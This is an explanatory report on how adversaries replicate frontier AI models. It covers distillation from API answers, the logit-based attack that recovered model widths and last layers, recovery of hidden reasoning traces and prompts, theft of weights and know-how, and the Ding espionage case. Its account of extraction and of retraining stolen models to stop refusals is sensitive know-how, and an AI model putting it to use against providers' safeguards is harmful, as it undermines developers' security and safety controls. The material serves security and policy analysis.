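# Replicating frontier AI models: what adversaries could gain in money and in knowledge of Western defences, and what limits them

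## What does it mean to replicate a frontier model, and why would an adversary want to?

Replicating an AI model means building or obtaining another model that reproduces its abilities or behaviour. Companies routinely do this to their own models, usually to get a smaller version that costs less to run. It became a security question because US officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of replicating American models on a large scale and without permission. According to AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns*, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the FBI have jointly warned that China-based firms train on the outputs of stronger American models to gain capabilities faster and at lower cost. Reuters, in *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026), raised the further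 concern that the practice could weaken US limits on sales of advanced chips to China.

A rival might want a replica for the money, since it could use or sell comparable AI without paying to develop it. It might also want to study the replica to learn about an opponent's defences. Malware detectors, military decision aids and the filters that stop a model from helping criminals can all depend on AI models, and someone with a good copy of such a model could look for its weak points in private.

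### Models, weights and access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) uses a definition of this kind. California law, as worded in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, instead defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. The definition by ability is more useful for thinking about replicas, because a copy might come close to the original's ability with much less computation and so never meet the legal test.

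A frontier model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, set by a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network, measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights to reduce those mistakes. The finished weights hold what the model has learned and fill terabytes of storage. Anyone who has the weights, enough computers and knowledge of the model's architecture (how its layers fit together) can run it without its owner's restrictions.

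Most customers use a model through a website or an API (application programming interface), a paid connection through which a program sends questions and receives answers. The weights stay on the provider's machines. Some developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, publish their weights for anyone to download. Nobody needs to copy these open-weight models by stealth, so the dispute is about models whose owners keep the weights private.

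Customers also use more than the model itself. Developers build it into a system that may include a chat window, web search, several models of different sizes and a filter that blocks harmful questions or answers. A replica of the model does not include the rest of that system.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from an enormous amount of text and other material, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates good example answers, such as worked solutions to physics problems. In reinforcement learning, it tries tasks and earns a reward for success, for instance when a program it has written passes its tests. These later stages need less compute (processing power) than pre-training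 but much more human labour. A stronger model can do some of that labour by writing the example answers or grading the attempts, which is one reason its outputs are so valuable to a competitor.

Building a frontier model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites a projection by the research institute Epoch AI that a training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

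### The routes to a replica

An adversary who wants the result without that bill has roughly four ways to go about it.

| Route | What it yields | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the model's answers (distillation) | A separate model with part of the original's ability, above all in the areas the adversary asked about | The original's weights, much of its safety training, and skills that the questions did not draw out |
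| Extracting parts of its design through the API | Exact facts about the original, such as the width of its layers | Almost all of the model, and anything that runs |
| Stealing the weights | The original itself, ready to run | The surrounding filters and tools, the computers to run it, and most of the skill to build its successor |
| Rebuilding from leaked or published know-how | The means to train comparable models, possibly for several generations | A finished model; the adversary supplies the compute, data and engineers |

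The current accusations concern distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, on the replies. This is ordinary engineering when the teacher's owner consents. Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller open-weight versions, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for distillation. CNAS uses the term "adversarial distillation" only for extraction at scale, through unauthorised access, that serves a foreign adversary or firms under its jurisdiction. Because the technique can be identical with or without permission, forbidden distillation is hard to spot.

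Because the student learns only from the teacher's answers, securing a company's weights does not stop it. The student's quality depends partly on how many answers the adversary can collect and how much compute it has for training, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026). The Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, also warns that a student can keep strong coding skills while learning little or nothing of the teacher's safety training. Its members have a commercial interest in raising the alarm, but the claim is plausible, because someone who collects answers to programming questions will collect few refusals. The method needs an existing teacher, so an adversary that relies on it may follow the leading developers quickly but cannot directly produce a model better than the best ones already available.

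A narrower kind of querying targets a model's design rather than its skills. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in queries. The attack relies on linear algebra. At each step of its output, a language model computes an internal list of *h* numbers, and its last layer turns that list into a much longer one, with a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. At most *h* of these longer lists can be linearly independent, however many an observer collects. Once new lists are all combinations of earlier ones, the number of independent lists gives *h*, the width of the model, which was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage.

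A model's width often correlates with its total size, so a competitor might want to know it. But the attack recovers only a small part of the model, which is useless on its own. After Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about the weakness, both companies changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The researchers also explained why methods that fully recover small networks do not scale to commercial language models. These models are orders of magnitude larger, contain components the methods cannot handle, and return answers with limited precision.

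An adversary who steals the weights doesn't need to do any of this querying. In 2024 RAND listed only two things a thief would still need: the architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights, and the compute to run the model. The compute would cost an estimated less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

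The reverse is true of know-how. In a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a thief who obtains a training method has nothing to run on the first day but can apply the method to one model after another. Doing so takes enough compute, data and engineering talent, though a thief without them might still sell the method to someone better equipped. A good deal of know-how is also already public. For example, researchers published the transformer, the network design underneath most of today's leading models, in an open paper.

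In practice the routes overlap. Weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them, and a laboratory with more know-how will presumably get more out of the same distilled answers.

### The thief and the scout

How good a replica is depends on what its maker wants it for. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two motives, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants the economic value of a model that somebody else paid to develop, while an adversary doing reconnaissance wants to study the original to attack it later or to learn about the private data it was trained on.

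The thief has the simpler aim, which Jagielski and Papernot's essay *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* describes as no longer having to pay for the API. China would also save computing power, which its developers are short of because of export controls. CNAS argues that when an American data centre generates the training material, Chinese developers can keep their own chips for other work.

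An adversary can use a replica to practise attacks on the original model. RAND's *Model Extraction*, a short guide to the attack of that name, compares stolen models to "training ranges" where attackers can look for vulnerabilities before they approach the original. A replica used this way is called a surrogate. It appeals to attackers because the original's owner, who might notice thousands of odd queries, doesn't see the ones sent to the surrogate.

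These purposes call for different measures of success. A replica's accuracy is the probability that its answer *g(x)* to an input *x* matches the correct answer *y*. Its fidelity is the probability that *g(x)* matches the original model's answer *f(x)*. The two would be equal if the original never made mistakes. Because real models do, a replica with high fidelity should repeat the original's errors, which makes it less accurate than one that avoids them.

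Suppose a spam filter judges 1,000 messages and gets 50 wrong. Replica A also gets 50 wrong, but a different 50, so it disagrees with the original on 100 messages and agrees on 900. Replica B gets 50 wrong too, but shares 45 of those errors with the original. Each makes five errors the other doesn't, so they disagree on ten messages and agree on 990. Both replicas are 95% accurate, so a company that wants to sell spam filtering has no reason to prefer one to the other. A spammer should strongly prefer B, because most of the messages that B misjudges also fool the original. A spammer who studied A's errors would learn almost nothing about the real filter.

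A high rate of agreement can make a replica seem closer to the original than it is. If two filters each correctly label 95% of the 1,000 messages as "spam" or "not spam", they must agree on at least 900, even if they have no mistakes in common. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 905 messages and share two or three mistakes. Agreement of 90% is therefore the lowest possible score for a replica this accurate, so the scout needs to know how many mistakes the filters share.

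In experiments, accuracy has been easier to achieve than fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues trained a replica to read digits in photographs of house numbers, using just 250 answers from the original plus the original's training images without their labels. The replica reached 95.8% accuracy, against the original's 97.4%. Its fidelity was 96.4%, but two models this accurate must agree on at least 93% of the images anyway.

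High fidelity was hard to reach even under conditions that no real adversary would have. In another experiment, the same team copied a classifier of small clothing pictures with full knowledge of its training set-up. Fidelity reached only about 93% on ordinary test images. On images that the team had altered to fool the original, it was 67%, and it rose only to 74% when the copy was trained with the same random starting values and order of examples as the original. Tiny variations in the chips' arithmetic were enough to make the models diverge. This is discouraging for a scout, who most wants to predict how the original will respond to altered inputs of this kind.

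Those percentages cannot safely be applied to frontier models. The clothing classifier picks one label from a short list, and Jagielski and colleagues counted only whether the labels matched. A frontier model writes open text and may answer the same question differently each time, so agreement is harder to measure. The results still suggest that training a copy on a model's answers, which can work well for an adversary who wants the model's abilities, works less well for one who wants to learn how the original behaves. Stolen weights would give the second adversary the original's full behaviour, but without any filters and tools the owner runs around the model.

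The economic gain from a replica depends mainly on its accuracy, meaning how often its answers are correct. A replica that avoids the original's mistakes is no less useful for making money, and may be a better product. The insight a replica gives into defences depends mainly on its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the original, because an adversary loses information about the original whenever the replica fails to reproduce one of its mistakes.

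## How is a model copied through its own answers?

Distillation began as a way for developers to shrink their own models. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) described how to transfer the ability of a large, slow model to a small one that is cheap to run. The researchers owned the large model and could see every number it produced. A rival who pays to use somebody else's model usually sees only the finished text, which rules out the original method, but a cruder one works well enough to worry the model's owner.

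### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model computes a score for every word in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It then draws the next word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. (Real models use tokens, but whole words make a simpler example.)

Suppose a teacher model and a student model each have a vocabulary of only three words and must continue the sentence "The cat slept on the". The table shows the probability each model gives to each word before training, and the direction in which two kinds of training would shift the student's probabilities.

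| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push from the teacher's probabilities | Push from one sampled answer, "sofa" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 | +0.50 |
| rug | 0.25 | 0.20 | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| moon | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

In distillation proper, the student trains to reduce a quantity known as the loss:

*L* = −Σ *tᵢ* log *sᵢ*

Here *tᵢ* is the teacher's probability for word *i*, *sᵢ* is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the example gives *L* = −(0.70 log 0.50 + 0.25 log 0.20 + 0.05 log 0.30), or about 0.95. The lowest possible value is about 0.75, which the student reaches when its probabilities equal the teacher's. *L* can't reach zero because the teacher gives probability to more than one word.

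Training adjusts each of the student's scores in proportion to *tᵢ* − *sᵢ*, the gap between the two probabilities. So one example teaches the student to make "sofa" much more likely, "rug" slightly more likely and "moon" much less likely.

Much of what a student model can learn from a teacher model lies in the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers. Hinton and colleagues point out that an image classifier is unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. A student trained on those probabilities learns which things resemble each other. However, the probabilities are often so small that they barely affect the student's training loss. For example, one handwritten 2 might get a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7.

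The remedy is a setting called temperature, *T*. The model divides each score *zᵢ* by *T* before converting it into a probability:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

At *T* = 1 the probabilities don't change. At *T* = 2 the teacher's probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 become roughly 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14, so the unlikely words count for more. Both models use the higher temperature during training, and the student returns to *T* = 1 afterwards. If the developer knows the correct answers, a second term in the loss can also reward the student for giving them.

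Hinton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a small one with ordinary training made 146. The same small network made only 74 when it also learned to match the large one's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. It still recognised about 87% of the 3s in the test, and 98.6% after they raised its scores for "3", which were generally too low. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to other digits.

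### What a text-only API leaves out

This kind of matching requires the teacher's full list of probabilities and a shared way of cutting text into tokens. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) reports that the strongest models for operating websites usually provide neither. The standard substitute, which *SODA* (2026) describes for models such as GPT-5 and Claude, is to collect the teacher's written answers and fine-tune the student to produce them. The loss for a teacher's answer is the sum of −log *s* over its words, where *s* is the probability the student gave to each word.

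If the teacher happens to write "sofa", the loss in the example is −log 0.50, or 0.69, and it falls to zero when the student is certain of "sofa". As the last column of the table shows, the student wrongly lowers its probability for "rug", even though the teacher's probability for that word was higher than the student's.

A customer who asked the same question 100 times could expect about 70 answers of "sofa", 25 of "rug" and five of "moon". But a one-in-a-million alternative would take about a million answers to appear once, and in long answers the possibilities multiply with every word. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, found that the single translation they selected carried on average only 1.3% of a translation model's total probability for German to English and 2.3% for Thai to English. Keeping the five best candidates raised this to only 2.8% and 3.8%.

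Kim and Rush had full access to their teacher model, so they could compare the methods directly. In translation between English and German, a student trained to copy the teacher's whole translations did better than one trained to match its probabilities word by word. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality.

*Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that text can be enough to copy a skill. The researchers trained a small model on school mathematics, raising the share of test problems it solved from 4% to 44.6%. They then used it as a teacher and tried to pass that gain to a student that had started from the same base model. The student recovered 12% of the gain from only the teacher's highest few scores at each position, 56% from the full scores, and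 96% from the teacher's written solutions.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the probabilities, because the students that learned from scores saw them only on the problems and not on worked solutions. The model was also tiny by frontier standards. Still, the student with the full scores matched the teacher's probabilities almost perfectly on the researchers' measure but acquired only about half the skill. The text therefore contains most of what a thief needs. A scout with only the text lacks the probabilities that would help show how the original behaves in unusual cases.

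A partial list of the teacher's probabilities may not help. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) found that a student model trained on fewer than 25 of the teacher's top probabilities did worse than one trained without a teacher. The student came close to the result with the full list only when it was trained on about 300.

A teacher model's text also mixes its decisions with its phrasing. A small student model that imitates a frontier model's prose uses part of its limited capacity on tone and wording, which *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* identifies as a significant drawback.

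### Four uses for a stronger model

A rival can do more with a good teacher model than collect answers for its own model to imitate. CNAS describes four uses, which support different stages of training.

The simplest method is to train on synthetic data, meaning training material that a model writes. Developers can use it in pre-training or in supervised fine-tuning. Text on the internet is finite, and owners keep many other datasets private, but a model will write as many examples as a customer pays for. The customer also chooses the subject, so a developer whose model is weak at repairing databases can request thousands of worked examples of repairs.

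The Interconnects newsletter essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that most of what people now call distillation is better called "synthetic data", and that it is arguably the most useful everyday tool for improving models. The essay also warns that outputs from a particular teacher model sometimes make a student model worse, for reasons that are hard to foresee.

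Reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer, are a more valuable kind of text. They too can be used in pre-training or supervised fine-tuning. The bare answer to a hard physics problem gives a student model one number to imitate. The trace also includes the intermediate results and the choice of method, which the student can apply to the next problem.

Providers hide reasoning traces from customers mainly to make their models harder to copy. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini shows summaries of its reasoning, while Anthropic offers what the paper calls controlled transparency. OpenAI treats the hidden text as something to monitor for its own purposes, so preventing copying isn't the only reason to hide it. Gemini used to show its traces, and according to Interconnects, Google probably stopped because it feared distillation.

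Hiding a model's reasoning traces gives only partial protection. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) recovered hidden traces in tests and found that they contained about five times as much text as the summaries shown to users.

A rival may not need a model's real reasoning traces to copy its reasoning. Zhang (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, trained models to write a plausible trace from a question, its answer and, where available, a summary of the reasoning. Student models trained on these reconstructions improved substantially at mathematics, science and coding. The reconstructions overlapped heavily with real traces where the two could be compared, but they are still guesses. That hardly matters to a developer who wants a student that reasons well, but it makes the reconstructions unreliable evidence of how the teacher reasons.

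Data cleaning leaves the least evidence. A strong model can remove duplicates and junk before pre-training, or find subtle mistakes in the worked solutions that a developer plans to use for fine-tuning. This helps because a student model also imitates the errors in its examples. Interconnects says that most distillation is of this fairly benign sort, in which a model reads a lot of existing material to produce a small amount of good training text. Many models can do this work. If the teacher only decides what to keep, the finished dataset may contain none of its sentences, and nobody could tell from reading it that a rival's model was involved.

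The teacher can also grade answers for reinforcement learning. According to CNAS, checking that 1 + 2 = 3 doesn't require a powerful model, but judging whether a program still works in every respect after being translated into another programming language does. A developer without a capable grader can't reliably recognise success on hard tasks, so it has trouble rewarding its model for it.

Grading also corrects a weakness of imitation. A student trained only to copy finished answers learns to continue from the teacher's words. In use, it has to continue from its own, and an early mistake can lead to text unlike anything in its training. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the alternative, in which the student writes several attempts and learns from feedback based on the teacher's answers to the same question.

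*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this built at Microsoft Research. The researchers trained a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and rewarded the student for answers that looked like the teacher's. This method consistently beat plain imitation. A student with 14 billion parameters performed comparably to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on one set of chat questions. An automatic grader scored the answers, so the result is little evidence of how the student would do on harder work such as long programming tasks.

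A teacher model can do only part of the work in reinforcement learning. As Interconnects points out, the student model has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the computing power. A developer can have those attempts graded through an API but must supply the chips to generate them.

The stages also build on one another. A student model improved by fine-tuning can solve more of the problems in reinforcement learning, so it can learn from solving harder ones. Better data early on therefore improves later training too, which may be why CNAS treats the four uses as parts of a single cycle.

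### What an API can reveal about a model's design

Until 2024, some APIs showed customers the probabilities of the few most likely next words along with the text, and also let them raise or lower the scores of chosen words. These features had legitimate uses, such as keeping a model from producing unwanted words. But by combining them, researchers could reconstruct the full list of scores and use such lists to infer facts about the model's design.

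A small example illustrates the attack by Carlini and colleagues, which recovered the last layers of ada and babbage. In this example, a model has a vocabulary of three words and a width *h* of 2. One question yields the scores (1, 1, 3) and another yields (2, −1, 3). A third yields (3, 0, 6), which is the sum of the other two, so it adds no information. Every further list of scores will also be a mixture of the first two, so an observer can conclude that the width is 2.

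For a real model, the researchers place the lists side by side in a matrix **Q**, which equals **W** × **H**, where **W** is the last layer and **H** holds the model's internal lists. Rounding errors make it hard to count the independent lists exactly, so they look for the point where additional directions in the data suddenly become negligible.

The researchers first checked the method on six open models whose widths were public. For five of them, the estimate was off by at most one. For GPT-2 Small the method gave 757, and the researchers found that this model uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions. They then tested the method on five OpenAI models with the company's permission.

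| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The team didn't carry out the full recovery on the three newer models, to protect their weights. Even for ada and babbage, it recovered only a scrambled form of the layer, **W** multiplied by an unknown square matrix.

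Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). For less than $1,000, they estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. Their raw measurement was 4,600 to 4,650, but they settled on 4,096 because designers tend to choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would inflate the count. Models of that width usually have around 7 billion parameters, so they guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo used about that many for each word. Its total parameter count could be much larger if it activated only some of its parts at a time.

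Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in what else the scores reveal. The set of score lists a model can produce is unique to it, so the set works as a signature. If the scores change but the signature stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden instruction or retrained part of the model. A new signature suggests more extensive retraining. They saw this as a benefit to customers, who could detect unannounced changes. They also argued that knowing the model's width would not help a competitor improve its own model.

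A model's next-token probabilities can also reveal instructions hidden from the customer. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses them to reconstruct a hidden prompt.

The 2024 attacks mostly no longer work. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers have stopped letting users adjust scores, and that they return at most the probability of the word the model produced. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) found that OpenAI was the only major provider still giving access to probabilities, and only for a few models.

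Ellis and colleagues tested what an outsider could still learn by combining these single probabilities with the time a model takes to respond. They tried this on 32 open models, and their estimates of width were off by 23% on average. Given a good figure for the width, their estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53% for models with more than 3 billion parameters.

A rival that could afford this method would almost certainly do better to spend the money on the model's answers. The median test used about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million, and the method needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as Carlini and colleagues' attack. By comparison, the fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 20 billion tokens, according to Interconnects.

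A cheaper method, described in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), needs only a model's text answers. It estimates the model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall. A model can't work out the founding year of a minor museum by reasoning, so it has to store the year in its weights. Earlier research suggests that models can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Li calibrated the test on 93 open-weight models. The estimates can be wrong by a factor of three either way, so a model that appears to have 1 trillion parameters could have between about 330 billion and 3 trillion. Models that refuse many questions will look smaller than they are.

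Finding out which model an application uses is much easier. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI services, cites a tool that distinguishes 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy after eight exchanges. Knowing the model is probably more useful to an adversary preparing an attack on a particular system than knowing the width of a layer.

### What the answers do not contain

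None of these techniques comes close to recovering all the weights. In LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, the last layer holds about 131 million of roughly 7 billion parameters, or 2%. In the 65-billion-parameter version, it holds about 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to go beyond that layer, because the calculations before it are not linear, so the algebra no longer applies.

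Unscrambling even the last layer looks impractical for large models. In the signature study, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the necessary queries would cost over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and more than $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. By their rough extrapolation, the calculation afterwards would take thousands of years with current methods.

Copying a model's skill does not give the copier its training data. A rival who distils another model's coding ability gets new examples of code, not the code that model was trained on. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Gong and Li, 2025) treats attacks that try to make a model repeat passages from its training text as a separate problem from copying what the model can do.

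The training code is harder still to recover, because a model's answers don't record how its developers filtered their data, which experiments failed or how they kept thousands of chips working together. Someone who has collected millions of good answers still has to work out how to train on them, which Interconnects describes as a research problem in its own right.

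## What do stolen weights or stolen know-how add?

No amount of querying gives an adversary all of a model's weights, or the code and methods that produced them. To get those, an adversary has to steal them from the company, either by breaking into its systems or with help from an insider.

### Owning the original

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the original model itself, while distillation produces a new model that behaves somewhat like the original. Given the same text, the stolen copy computes the same next-word probabilities as the owner's copy, apart from tiny rounding differences between chips. It also makes the same mistakes, including mistakes on altered inputs, which distilled models often fail to reproduce.

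A thief who runs the model privately avoids the limits of the API. The owner can't see the thief's questions, charge for them or cut off access. The thief can also read the model's full reasoning traces and the probability it assigns to every word in its vocabulary, and so could use whichever method worked best to distil it into a smaller, cheaper model.

With the weights, a thief can also record the model's internal calculations to investigate why a particular input makes it fail, which is much harder through an API. The thief can retrain the model too, perhaps to improve it at a specialised task or to stop it refusing dangerous requests. Both require suitable chips and the software to run such a large model on them.

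A stolen copy of a model goes out of date as the owner trains new versions. A thief who can't do the same must steal again or fall behind.

The gain depends a good deal on which model the thief takes. A rival can distil from a model that is already on sale, so stealing its weights saves effort and gives a better copy than distillation would. Companies also keep stronger models for internal use, sometimes for months before release, and outsiders can't distil these because they can't query them. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary, argues that an adversary that wants to lead must steal these unreleased models, because stealing only released ones would leave it a fast follower.

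The commentary also warns that if China stole a model able to automate AI research, the global balance of technological power could reverse. This forecast assumes that China could build data centres and power supplies fast enough to use the model on a huge scale.

### Five levels of attacker

The 2024 RAND study set out how much security a company would need to protect its weights from different kinds of thief. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to gain access to the weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these against other targets. Some of the equipment is cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

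RAND sorted attackers into five levels by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defined a security level to match each. Brass-Gershovich's team later used the same attacker levels to work out how a company could protect its know-how. The last column of the table gives examples from that work.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Some measures for protecting know-how |
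|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Software that detects intrusions |
| 2 | Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but much more access | Formal secrecy labels, a ban on personal devices, monitoring of staff behaviour |
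| 4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Soundproof rooms, shielding against radio signals, strict rules on foreign travel |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Isolated sites, security clearances, living quarters on site |

RAND says that defences at levels 1 to 4 can "likely" stop the attacker each level is meant to stop, but that at level 5, the highest, a company could only "plausibly" claim to stop most of the operations aimed at it.

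Much of the protection for weights comes from keeping them in few places and making them slow to move. At level 2, the company stores them only on servers. At level 3, authorised staff reach them through software that makes copying harder, and at level 4, hardware limits how fast data can leave. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and the machines that hold them can send out one megabyte per second, copying everything would take 23 days, which gives the owner time to notice the theft.

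In 2024 RAND warned that if AI improved rapidly, adequate security would need investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be". AI has improved rapidly since then, and it is hard to tell from outside whether security has kept up. In August 2025 AI Frontiers said it was impossible to tell exactly which of RAND's security levels each company had reached, but noted that Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level 2. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said only that most frontier developers might already be taking the measures in levels 1 and 2 for know-how.

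Level 2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. If the leading companies are still near Level 2, they can't be confident of stopping a determined employee, let alone a foreign intelligence service.

### The value of a method

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the know-how worth protecting "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. An insight might be a new network design, a better way to clean training data, or a cheaper way to run a finished model. The definition excludes weights, raw data and general knowledge that is public.

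One example of valuable know-how is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its further training. An adversary that had learned the technique before researchers published it could have made every language model it trained afterwards more useful.

Better methods also let a rival do more with the same compute. From 2012 to 2023, the compute a language model needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months as algorithms improved. At that rate, stealing the latest methods would help a developer whose own are two years old as much as having eight times as many chips.

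That estimate overstates what a thief gains, because the trend includes published advances, which nobody needs to steal. A rival may also discover a secret method independently. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might stay valuable for years.

The benefit of a stolen training method grows with the computing power a rival already has. A method that halves the compute needed for training is worth an extra 10,000 chips to a company that has 10,000, but only ten to a university group that has ten. A large developer short of chips could well gain more from a major training method than from one set of weights, which a newer model will soon overtake. A group with few chips and engineers would gain more from the weights.

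DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models give some idea of what good methods can achieve. They competed with leading American models on several benchmarks, reportedly with about a tenth of the compute and budget. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this at least partly to algorithmic innovations. But the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported covered only V3's final training run, not the earlier research and experiments. Analysts estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware, so it had a large investment in chips as well as good methods.

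### Why ideas are harder to guard

At one megabyte per second, someone could send out a ten-page description of a training method in a fraction of a second. They could also simply remember it. Participants in the workshop behind the later RAND study said that even an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call. Valuable ideas are not necessarily longer or more complicated than trivial ones, so a company can't count on their size to protect them.

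An idea may also be spread across code, documents, chat messages and slides, as well as the memories of everyone who works with it. A company can keep weights off laptops, but it can't easily stop engineers from knowing the methods they have to apply. An internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase could also reveal one team's secrets to another.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of obtaining insights. Most come from the earlier study of weights, but six are new:

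- drawing employees out in conversation
- exploiting former employees
- watching or listening from outside the premises
- watching or listening from inside them
- reading a screen over somebody's shoulder
- tampering with training data so that a model later gives secrets away.

The experts consulted worried most about spying through people. They also judged several methods feasible even for an amateur with $1,000, including tricking staff and finding exposed passwords, because such methods exploit human and organisational mistakes and need little technical skill.

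The main defence is to divide up the research so few people know all of it. At level 2 this is an informal habit. At level 4 encryption separates the groups, so a spy hired into one group can't read another's files. At level 5 nobody may work in more than one of the most secret groups.

Such divisions hinder research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. The experts disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth it. Both sides generally accepted that security was needed and that these measures had serious drawbacks, so they mostly disagreed about how much a particular company's secrets are worth.

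Rivals can learn some things from a product as soon as it goes on sale. Once customers could use models that reasoned step by step before answering, rivals knew the approach worked and could try to reproduce it.

### Known thefts and intrusions

The best-documented case concerns know-how. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents from Google's network between May 2022 and April 2023, while he was a software engineer there. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer, details that can't be learned from a model's answers. None of the trade secrets the Department described were model weights.

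Ding was founding an AI company in China at the time, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge left the theft convictions in place but overturned the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

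Former Google engineer Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison for stealing AI trade secrets, and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). He is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reported in October that the sanctions cover five Chinese entities (*US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

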